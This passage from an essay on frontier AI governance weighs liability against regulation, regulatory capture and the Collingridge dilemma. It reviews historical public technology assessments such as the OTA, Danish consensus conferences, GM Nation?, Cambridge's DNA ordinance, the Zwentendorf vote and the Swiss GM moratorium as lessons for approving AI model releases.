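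Regulation avoids the problem of unpaid damages by requiring care in advance, but the regulator may know less than the company. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares regulation with liability on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage on running costs, because courts act only after someone is harmed. After a severe attack using a frontier model, however, the developer probably couldn't pay for all the damage, and it would probably be hard to sue, especially because a criminal chose to carry out the attack.

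Combining liability with regulation is often best. In a numerical example from Shavell's 1983 paper, parties could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator sets one standard for all of them because it cannot tell them apart. When parties have $70,000 in assets and face a 65% chance of suit, liability alone works better than regulation alone, and combining them works better than either. The regulator can then lower the required spending on care from about $86 to $76, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than the standard requires. When assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of suit to 50%, regulation alone works best and adding liability brings no further benefit.

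A regulator could examine each of the dozen or so frontier developers individually, so a uniform standard is less of a handicap than in the example. Shavell's basic theory also assumes that the company knows how much harm it could do. AI companies often don't, and a government may know more about some dangers, such as the abilities of hostile hackers. Shavell considers a similar case, in which each side knows something the other does not, and finds that the case for regulation is stronger when companies underestimate the risk. All these calculations assume that the regulator is trying to serve the public.

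### Whose interests the regulator serves

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and one of the most valuable uses of this power to an industry is keeping out new competitors. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

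An industry can win such favours in a democracy because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. US limits on oil imports cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year by Stigler's account, but each voter lost too little to justify studying the policy and campaigning against it. Oil companies gained enough to justify the effort, and could offer politicians votes and money in return.

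Approval regulation for frontier AI would control who can enter the market. An established company can spread the cost of long safety tests over a large revenue, whereas a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. Established companies might therefore support a licensing office and help write demanding rules. Regulatory capture can also make a regulator too lenient, which researchers call corrosive capture. The effect on safety depends on which kind of capture prevails, since overly demanding rules block safe models from newcomers, while corrosive capture lets through dangerous models from established companies.

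Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think Stigler's followers find capture too easily. A favourite piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission. Olney expected the commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records an interested observer's prediction, not what the commission went on to do. They would call a regulator captured only if somebody can state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intentionally caused an appreciable part of that shift.

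They also separate weak capture, which leaves the public better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. Later in the book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that companies influence an AI regulator would be a reason to repair the regulator, and to abolish it only in extreme cases.

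Under the earlier assumptions, if lobbying raises an official's estimate of a V = −1 model by 1, that official approves the model half the time instead of 16% of the time. A panel could limit the effect. If two of its five members are lobbied this way and all five make independent errors, the majority approves the model 14% of the time, slightly less often than one uncaptured official deciding alone. The panel loses that advantage if all five members depend on the same companies for data, staff or later jobs.

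Frontier AI differs from Stigler's industries in ways that could make regulatory capture easier or harder. A dozen companies can organise more easily than thousands of farmers, but they may want different rules, since an open-weight developer has little to gain from rules written for hosted services. The government is also a customer for the most capable models and may want them for defence. Stigler's account centres on industries seeking favours, so it is less useful for understanding a president who uses a safety office to punish one company or help another.

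### Acting before the evidence arrives

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a problem that even an honest and well-funded authority would face. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* sets out the argument from his 1980 book that society can easily control a technology when it is new, but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive because people and businesses depend on the technology.

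Governments followed this pattern with cars, letting millions of dirty vehicles onto the roads before requiring cleaner ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the delay was tolerable because regulation eventually caught up, but warns that such a strategy works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. The article also describes fisheries, where nobody knows how large a catch the stock can bear and political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate. AI testers with an ambiguous result and a launch date could face the same pressure.

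The dilemma is often less severe than Collingridge's summary suggests. A new technology can cause harm through a familiar mechanism. For instance, regulators could predict the pollution from a new kind of factory because they already understood the chemicals. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but their dangers were concentrated in a limited number of sites or standardised designs, run by competent organisations that could build in several layers of protection. According to the article, risk is hardest to manage when it depends on how people respond to a technology, or when its abilities are broad and poorly defined.

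Frontier AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Pre-release tests and internal use can reveal some dangers before the public has access, which weakens the claim that nobody can know about them early. AI-assisted break-ins use weaknesses that security staff already understand, and hosted models run in data centres that a few companies control. But a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never tested, and some harms depend on what millions of users decide to try. Each new model also brings new unknowns, so experience with the last one may not be enough.

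Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma more often than they engage with his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on a few very large systems, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from mistakes. Releasing an AI model in stages keeps options open, since each stage produces evidence while the developer can still change course. Customers can make a later recall less disruptive by keeping a second supplier. An authority following Collingridge would demand the most evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights.

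## Advisory public assessments of technology since the 1970s

Starting in the 1970s, several governments tried to avoid Collingridge's dilemma by setting up bodies to study technologies while they were still new. These bodies could give advice but couldn't stop a technology. Anyone who wants a technical office or a citizens' panel to rule on AI models can still learn from them how long careful study takes, how lay people handle technical evidence, and what politicians do with advice they are free to ignore.

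### The US Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, members of the US Congress complained that they had to judge expensive technical programmes on the word of the officials and scientists who wanted the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to inform it early about the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, describes how the OTA worked.

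Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that set the office's policies and appointed its director. Staff could start a study only if a committee chair or the board asked for one, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. They hired contractors, consulted panels of experts and interest groups, and put their drafts through peer review. Their reports set out Congress's options without recommending any. The office could demand information from federal departments, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. But the law barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so an office set up on the same terms today would have to rely on other people's tests of an AI model.

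The OTA published about 750 reports, memoranda and other papers in just over two decades, and the Congressional Research Service credits it with helping to shape laws on energy, health care and national security. Even its supporters complained that it was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports had too often arrived well after the decision. Staff partly made up for the delays with briefings, testimony and shorter papers.

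The office also had trouble convincing people that it was neutral. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused its staff of trying to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The OTA's director had three analysts review the disputed study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt argued decades later that the staff had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Whether a missile shield would work is largely a technical question, like whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, but critics still saw the office's answer as a political attack.

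Although the OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, Republicans cut off its funding in 1995, after winning control of Congress in the 1994 elections, as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. Their main argument was that other agencies did the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that sceptics had raised very similar concerns before the office existed. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the OTA's budget, praised its staff but still wanted to close it. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, one of the proposed replacements, employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists.

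The office may have lacked supporters outside Congress. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) cites Richard Sclove, who ran the Loka Institute, a non-profit that promotes public involvement in science. Sclove suggested that the office might have had more defenders if it had involved ordinary citizens. It mostly heard from experts and organised groups, although some former staff angrily reject the charge that it left the public out.

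Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts about the model, particularly among conservatives. The accounting office, now called the Government Accountability Office, took on some of the OTA's work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

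### How a Danish consensus conference works

Denmark set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. The Board developed the consensus conference by adapting a method from the US National Institutes of Health, which had begun gathering medical experts in 1977 to settle a dispute over breast cancer screening. According to Guston, the Danes replaced the experts with lay people and extended the method from medicine to technology in general.

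Sclove described the procedure in a 1995 essay for the Context Institute. The Board chooses a topic and advertises in newspapers for volunteers, who send letters describing themselves and their reasons for wanting to take part. From these letters it picks about 15 people who roughly reflect the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it. A panel might include an office worker, a refuse collector and a graduate from an unrelated profession. Participedia, an online reference work on public participation, describes the members as selected by lot, but in Sclove's account only volunteers could be chosen.

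The panel then meets for two preparatory weekends to discuss a background paper on the politics of the topic and write down the questions its members want answered. The Board recruits experts to suit those questions and looks for people who disagree with one another. The experts include scientists, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of interest groups. Each of them answers the panel's questions in writing and in everyday language.

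The conference itself usually lasts three days and is open to the press and the public. The experts present their answers and the panel cross-examines them. The members then deliberate among themselves, write a report and present it at a press conference, and the Board passes it to members of parliament. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), an academic evaluation of the method, explains that the members are supposed to reach a shared understanding through discussion instead of voting or bargaining. A panel under pressure to agree could end up with wording too vague to be useful. Sclove thought a reasoned account of the members' disagreements would be just as useful as a consensus.

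Organising a consensus conference took about six months, by Sclove's estimate, compared with about two years for a published OTA report.

### Influence on the Danish parliament

The first consensus conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament decided afterwards not to fund animal gene technology under a public research programme, but the panel may not have caused that decision. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s and a 1986 law that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms, so Parliament was already wary of the technology before the panel met.

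Other conferences came shortly before a decision. In 1989 one panel considered irradiation, which preserves food by exposing it to radiation, and parliament adopted a policy against using it on anything except dry spices. Guston mentions legislation that followed another 1989 conference on human genome research. In 1992 a panel on animal breeding called the genetic engineering of new pets "entirely unacceptable", but approved of the same methods for developing a cancer treatment. Sclove reports in a Context Institute essay that these conclusions influenced later legislation. The panel distinguished between uses of a technology, as an authority does when it attaches conditions to the release of a model.

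The 1995 conference came closest to addressing deployment. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* records that the organisers wanted lay people's views on whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all, before parliament made its decisions.

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, tried to measure this influence by surveying members of parliament, interviewing some of them in depth and polling the public on its awareness of the conferences. The results, as Guston summarises them, suggest that the conferences substantially influenced debate within parties and in parliament. Joss concluded that public participation helps parliament assess a technology but can't replace parliament's own assessment. The survey has a weakness, since politicians who call a report useful may have agreed with it before they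 read it.

In 2009 the Board tried a similar idea across borders. About 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed global warming on the same day, and the organisers presented the results at that year's UN climate summit in Copenhagen. The exercise was a rare attempt to apply something like the all-affected principle.

According to Participedia, there were more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the Danish government dissolved the Board. A non-profit foundation took over the Board's work in 2012 but did not receive its annual state subsidy. Like the OTA, the Board was funded by the politicians it advised, so it depended on their continuing to want its advice.

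### The first American panel

The first American consensus conference, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place in April 1997, 18 months after the OTA closed. Its organisers included two universities, a magazine and several non-profit groups. Seven to nine months later, Guston and his graduate students interviewed 37 people involved, including 14 of the 15 panel members.

The organisers obtained 2,000 random telephone numbers in the Boston area, and student volunteers called about half of them. Nine panel members came from those calls. The organisers recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse. Members received 100 dollars a day for seven days' work, and the whole project cost about 64,000 dollars. They prepared over two weekends, heard from 16 experts and published a four-page statement.

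None of the people the students interviewed could name a law, budget or regulation that the panel had changed. The organisers mainly wanted to test whether the method would work in the United States, and no public authority had asked for the panel's advice. Congress had already passed a major telecommunications law in 1996. Regulators still had to settle many of the details, but the panel was free to set its own agenda and chose not to discuss the pending decisions. A severe snowstorm also kept a *New York Times* reporter away.

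Nine of the 14 panel members said they had learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, but only four felt better able to influence public decisions. Eleven of the 20 organisers, advisers and experts said they had learned about citizen participation, particularly that lay people could make reasoned judgements. Most of these organisers and experts had already favoured more participation, so their praise is weak evidence.

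The choice of witnesses also affected what the panel learned. It heard from three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critics, and it recommended putting computers in every school. One member of the steering committee left the hearings convinced that there was no evidence computers improved learning. A panel judging a frontier model could depend even more on its witnesses, because the developer's staff may be the only people who have studied the model closely.

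### GM Nation?

Britain tried a much larger exercise in 2003. Genetically modified (GM) crops had been controversial for years, and protesters had attacked the fields where the government was testing the crops' effects on wildlife. An official advisory commission recommended a public debate, and the government agreed to sponsor one, along with a review of the science and a study of the costs and benefits. It promised to consider the views of lay people as well as those of its experts when it decided whether farmers could grow the crops commercially (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

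*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the debate's design. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to find out how people thought about the subject, eight of them with members of the public who were not already involved in it. The main debate, GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. It included six large national meetings, about 40 meetings hosted mostly by local authorities and other major organisations, and more than 600 local ones. Around 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires, about half of them through the debate's website.

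Anyone could come to a meeting or fill in the questionnaire, so the answers might reflect only the views of the people who cared most. As a check, the organisers recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population into ten closed discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read about GM crops on their own and kept diaries of what they found. They filled in the questionnaire at the start and again just before the second discussion.

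The organisers' report came out in September 2003. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* summarises its conclusions: people were generally uneasy about GM crops, few wanted to see them grown commercially soon, and many mistrusted both the government and the companies involved. People who engaged more with the subject also became more strongly opposed. That could be because they learned more, but the 77 had no comparison group of their own, so nobody can tell how much of any change in their answers came from learning rather than from the choice of reading material or news coverage in those two weeks.

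Rowe and colleagues evaluated the exercise without payment, because its budget didn't cover an evaluation. They judged it against the organisers' aims, the participants' comments and criteria from earlier research, such as whether the participants were representative and whether the result influenced policy. They observed meetings, interviewed organisers, followed the news coverage and commissioned a national opinion survey. The organisers were so slow to define their aims that the evaluators didn't receive a final list of them until after the first workshop.

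Participants enjoyed the large meetings and mostly thought them fair, but they were not representative of the public and viewed GM food more negatively than the public did. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) quotes Nick Pidgeon, one of the evaluators, as saying that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated. Still, the national survey confirmed widespread concern about the risks, and 79% of respondents agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food.

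The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decisions on 9 March 2004. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, she opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape under the conditions tested, and agreed in principle to GM maize with restrictions on how farmers grew it. All three decisions followed advice based on the field trials. Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had affected the decisions.

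John Whittingdale, speaking for the opposition, asked why the government had held a debate if it meant to ignore the 90% of the public who opposed the crops. He was treating people who had chosen to take part as if they were the whole country. Beckett replied that the advisory commission had never intended the debate as a referendum. In FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004), the environmental group Friends of the Earth accused ministers of completely disregarding public opinion. The company behind the maize then withdrew, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported.

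### Tracing the effects

| Case | Time taken | Decision that followed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–1995 | 18 months to two years for a full report | Laws in several fields drew on its reports | Many reports came after the decision |
| Danish panel on gene technology, 1987 | About six months, typically | Parliament refused research money for animal gene technology | A restrictive law predated the panel |
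| Danish panel on food irradiation, 1989 | About six months, typically | Parliament opposed irradiation except for dry spices | Nobody knows what parliament would have done otherwise |
| Danish panel on animal breeding, 1992 | About six months, typically | Some influence on later legislation | The evidence comes from an advocate of the method |
| US panel on telecommunications, 1997 | About three months from first steering meeting to report | None | The panel avoided pending decisions |
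| GM Nation?, 2003 | Six weeks of debate, and eight more months until the decision | No clear effect on the choice of crops | Ministers relied on field trials |

Denmark, where an official body linked to parliament ran the panels, has the best record. That fits Guston's view that a panel needs a client waiting for its advice. But Denmark differs from Britain and the United States in many other ways, and a handful of cases can't show which difference mattered. A parliament willing to pay for lay advice may also be more willing to listen to it.

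Case studies have a further problem if evaluators decide what counts as success only after seeing the results. Rowe and colleagues compare this to a football match whose goalposts stay invisible until the final whistle. They set most of their own criteria at or near the start of GM Nation?, but few others have done the same. Rowe (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, still found very few evaluations of public engagement. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, a case study of a 2003 Danish conference, likewise notes that researchers had seldom studied in practice whether such events make expertise more democratic.

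The evaluations also covered whether a process was fair and whether politicians listened, but not whether the advice was right. The Danish parliament may have followed a panel's advice when it was wrong. A legislature comparing a lay panel with a regulator or a company to judge AI models would want to know how often each stops a safe product or allows a dangerous one. Advisory panels have no such record because they had no power to decide. Members might also behave differently if their decision were final, and companies would have more reason to lobby them. The few cases in which citizens or voters could stop a technology are better evidence on that point.

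### Criticisms and replies

Marchant and Askland (2003), writing about biotechnology, argue that most methods of public participation either involve only a few people, often from interest groups, or are open to everyone but can't ensure that participants are well informed. GM Nation?'s open meetings had the second problem, and its organisers could arrange closer study with only 77 people. Consensus conferences are also small, and since their members volunteer, they attract people with the time and confidence to apply. It's also unclear whom the members should resemble, because, as Fixdal (1997) points out in *Consensus conferences as 'extended peer groups'*, nobody has settled how to define the public affected by a decision.

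Sclove accepted in his Context Institute essay that 15 people would be a weak statistical sample of the United States. He answered that they only give advice, and that hearing from 15 ordinary citizens is better than hearing from none. On important questions, a government could also convene several panels, and it should pay the members so that poorer and busier people can take part. This is a good defence of an advisory panel, but it is much weaker for a panel with a veto, because 15 volunteers who can stop a product from reaching hundreds of millions of people need a better claim to represent them.

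Critics also object that whoever pays for a panel decides what it may discuss. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 conferences, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on GM food, and finds that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue. For example, a government could ask a panel which safeguards a new AI model needs without asking whether the company should release it. The Danish method gives members some protection by letting them write their own questions, though the Board still chooses the topic and the witnesses. The American panel had more freedom but chose to avoid the questions that officials were about to answer. A sponsor could reduce both problems by naming the pending decision and leaving the panel free to recommend any outcome, including blocking the release.

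The most common complaint is that these assessments have little influence, which can make people cynical about taking part. The Open University attributes some of the cynicism about GM Nation? to the lack of an agreed link between the debate and government policy. Practitioners reply that influence on policy isn't the only benefit. In a later account, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues call GM Nation? imperfect but successful in getting many people to discuss a complex subject seriously. Guston found similar benefits in Boston, but he thought it would be "a cruel hoax" to keep holding panels without trying to make them matter. All 14 members interviewed would have joined another panel, and some said the chance to affect policy was an important reason.

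Timing was a problem in every country except perhaps Denmark. OTA reports often reached Congress too late, and GM Nation? took place before the evidence was ready. In the Green Liberal Democrats' *GM PUBLIC DEBATE WAS A FIG LEAF* (2003), Andrew George, a Liberal Democrat member of parliament, complained that the public had to give its opinion before the science review, the economic study and the field trial results were available, and he wanted to run the debate again. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) recognised the debate as an innovative attempt but criticised its lack of clear aims. In 2026, *The Danish Consensus Conference* still included timing and institutional commitment among its criteria for assessing the method.

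Public assessments would be harder to time for a frontier model. Even the Danish procedure takes about six months, and Anthropic released a public version of its first Mythos-class model in less than three. A panel convened when a company announces a model would probably report after the launch, and its report would be useless if the company had already published the weights. The panel could instead consider questions that apply to many models, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or who should bear the burden of proof when tests are unclear. Testers could then apply its answers to each new model within days, if the legislature had already adopted them.

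## Cases in which citizens or voters could stop a technology

Elected councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and voters in Austria and Switzerland had the power to stop a technology, unlike the lay panels in Denmark, Boston and Britain, which politicians were free to ignore. The Cambridge councillors held up genetic research for seven months. Austrian voters refused to let a finished nuclear power station start. Swiss voters banned the growing of genetically modified crops for five years, and their parliament has since extended the ban to 25 years.

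### Genetic research in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different sources. For example, they can put a gene from an animal virus into a bacterium. Biologists developed the techniques in the early 1970s and were the first to worry that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In 1974 a group of them published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments.

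In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the paused research. The historian Christoffer Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, counts 155 participants. Most were molecular biologists, but they included 16 journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist. After three days they agreed to end the pause and draw up safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funded much of the work, published guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by their physical barriers, such as air locks, and called for host organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory.

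The organisers of Asilomar had hoped to keep discussion of the risks among scientists, but their restraint made other people suspicious. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day, a local news site, that people saw the pause as an admission that the work was dangerous. Fredrickson (1991), a former NIH director, makes a similar point in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writing that scientists put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. A company that delays an AI model and explains why could face the same reaction.

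Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years, read about the plan in a weekly newspaper and called a public hearing. *Current Opinion* (1976), an account from that autumn by the activist group Science for the People, reports that the council voted 5–4 at a second hearing on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on recombinant DNA work that needed P3 or P4 containment. Leber describes a halt to all recombinant DNA experiments, but the activists complained at the time that work considered safer was continuing. Time's *Doomsday* also mentions only P3 research, and reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to stop at the council's request. The moratorium therefore began as something close to a request, though the council could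 pass a binding ordinance if the universities refused.

The council also asked for a review board. In a letter to the councillors, the city manager, James Sullivan (1976), explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He rejected a panel of scientists because the scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without a settled view. Instead he appointed nine residents:

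- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- an environmental policy scholar
- a businessman and former mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee

None of the group's members did research in the field, but they were hand-picked rather than sampled from the public, and they had plenty of medical and political experience.

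Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. According to *Testing 'God's Law'*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

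The board's most important addition was a requirement that every P3 experiment use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. In *DNA, Eventually*, another *Crimson* article, Dalton traces this rule to a University of Michigan study and quotes the biochemist Matthew Meselson as saying that the combined precautions would be safe even for P4 experiments. Meselson, who supported the research, and the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed it, both praised the board. Wald's praise is the stronger evidence that the process was fair, because the board had recommended what he was trying to prevent.

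On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which the council rejected. The council then adopted the board's recommendations 9–0. Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit to record his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, test altered organisms for resistance to antibiotics and check whether any had survived in workers' intestines. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. Violators faced fines of 200 dollars a day, and the health commissioner could close their premises. The ordinance also banned any experiment that the NIH considered too dangerous for a P3 laboratory using the weakened bacteria.

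The council made the decision, and the citizens on the board advised it but never held a veto. But the council had already stopped the work and was waiting for their answer, so the board, unlike the 1997 Boston panel, had a decision-maker committed to considering its advice.

The hold also delayed little research, because Harvard's laboratory was not due to open until May or June 1977, although MIT had some P3 laboratories ready to use. Leber adds that the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time Harvard finished building, so nobody used the new laboratory for P3 experiments. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city and that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis. That record suggests the early fears were exaggerated, but the councillors could not have known this in 1976, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

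Cambridge kept its rules and adapted them. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), laboratories must renew their permits every year, and the commissioner must normally hold a hearing before revoking one. But if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat, the commissioner can close a laboratory first and hold the hearing afterwards. An authority over AI models would need a similar emergency power to stop an imminent open-weight release.

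Leber warns that later writers have idealised the episode as a model of public participation, and one of the standard histories is by Sheldon Krimsky, the policy scholar on the board. The process also had weaknesses. Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides at the council's hearings. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the *Crimson* that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Sullivan's instructions to the board covered containment, compliance and accidents but did not mention misuse, which is one of the main worries about frontier AI.

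### The Zwentendorf referendum

Austria decided in 1968 to build a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. The conservative People's Party governed then, but the Social Democrats had replaced it by the time construction began, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* by Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the country's museum of contemporary history. Organised opposition grew from 1975, and in June 1978 the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum. The plant was finished by then and had every permit it needed, according to *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* by PLAGE, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

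According to *Before the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, Kreisky expected to win and wanted a public mandate to start the reactor. Parliament passed a law in July allowing the reactor to start, but the law would take effect only if voters approved it. They rejected it on 5 November by 1,606,308 votes (50.47%) to 1,576,839 (49.53%), on a turnout of 64%. The reactor could have started if 14,735 people had switched from no to yes.

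Estimates of what the unused plant cost vary widely. *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, a newspaper report published two days after the vote, gives 425 million dollars, while Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* puts construction at more than 14 billion schillings, or about 1 billion euros. PLAGE says the strongest argument for a yes vote was that the country couldn't waste all that money. The money was gone whichever way people voted, but the argument had some force because a finished plant can produce electricity with no further construction costs. A vote in 1968, before the plant was built, would have cost the losing side less. There would be the same pressure to use a finished AI model.

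Party politics makes the result hard to interpret. Trade unions and employers' associations both supported the plant. But Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, writes that the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition, even though the opposition had approved the plant while in power. Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, though he stayed in office after the defeat. The hint gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

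PLAGE disputes the common view that people voted no mainly to oppose Kreisky. It points out that this view helped politicians who wanted another attempt, because they could claim that a vote on the merits would have passed. The ballots can't settle the argument. The result was so close that any motive that moved even one voter in a hundred could have decided it.

The decision lasted, but not only because voters had made it. Parliament banned the production of electricity from nuclear fission on 15 December 1978 (Nuclear Monitor, *The AAI-Page*, 1998). Kreisky and the next government still looked into starting the plant, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich, and they gave up only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The reactor stood ready for those eight years, and the majority against it had been less than one percentage point. A company that lost a similar vote on a finished AI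 model would also still have the model, and a strong reason to ask again for permission to deploy it.

### The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops

Swiss campaigners can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. On 27 November 2005, a majority of voters and of cantons accepted one such proposal, an initiative for food from farming without genetic engineering. The amendment banned the cultivation of genetically modified plants until 27 November 2010. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, researchers could still run field trials, and companies could still seek permission to sell genetically modified food and animal feed.

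Since then parliament has extended the moratorium five times by ordinary law, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030, for reasons that changed over time. In *GMO-free agriculture* (2009), the Swiss Federal Council asked for three more years to develop the scientific basis for a decision. Later, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government needed to work out how farmers could grow modified and unmodified crops in the same country while protecting consumers' choice. By the 2020s the main difficulty was gene editing, a newer set of methods that can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species.

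The original ban had treated genetic modification as one category, and gene editing made that harder to defend. In 2021 some members of the lower house tried to exempt edited plants, but the house extended the whole moratorium by 144 votes to 27, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. But parliament ordered the government to propose, by mid-2024, a risk-based system for authorising new breeding methods. The government missed that deadline, and Swissinfo reported in late 2024 that the government planned to present a bill in early 2026.

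The delay then led to another extension, because the moratorium would have expired before the new rules existed. AgroPages reports fears of a legal vacuum. A parliamentary committee proposed two more years, but the government asked for five and got them. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the lower house voted 153 to 42 in favour, and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it.

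A more favourable reading of these majorities is that a cautious public got the policy it wanted from its elected representatives, but the votes could also reflect inertia. Supporters of an extension never had to show that the crops were dangerous, only that the country wasn't ready to decide. The expiry date made parliament revisit the question every few years, but nobody was required to finish the work that would have made the moratorium unnecessary.

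The pressure to finish now comes from abroad. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. Plants with up to 20 genetic changes would be exempt from the strict labelling rules, but some alterations, such as adding bacterial genes that produce a pesticide, would still require a label (Adami 2026, *Neue Gentechnik-Regeln in der EU*). In Switzerland, both supporters and opponents of genetic engineering responded by calling for action (Schuller 2026, *Gentech*).

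### Speed, expertise and the choice of question

| | Cambridge | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision | Two weeks from first hearing to moratorium, then seven months to the ordinance | About five months from the announcement to the vote | At least 15 months from the government's formal response to the vote |
| Use of expertise | A lay board questioned witnesses for 75 hours | Voters relied on the public campaign | Voters relied on the public campaign |
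| Who framed the question | The city manager | The government and parliament | The campaigners |
| How to reverse the decision | The council could amend its ordinance | Parliament could change the law and start the intact plant | The ban would expire unless parliament renewed it |

Cambridge acted quickly because its council stopped the work before studying it. A legislature could likewise put an immediate hold on an AI model and then convene a lay inquiry, but the inquiry would take at least as long as a Danish consensus conference.

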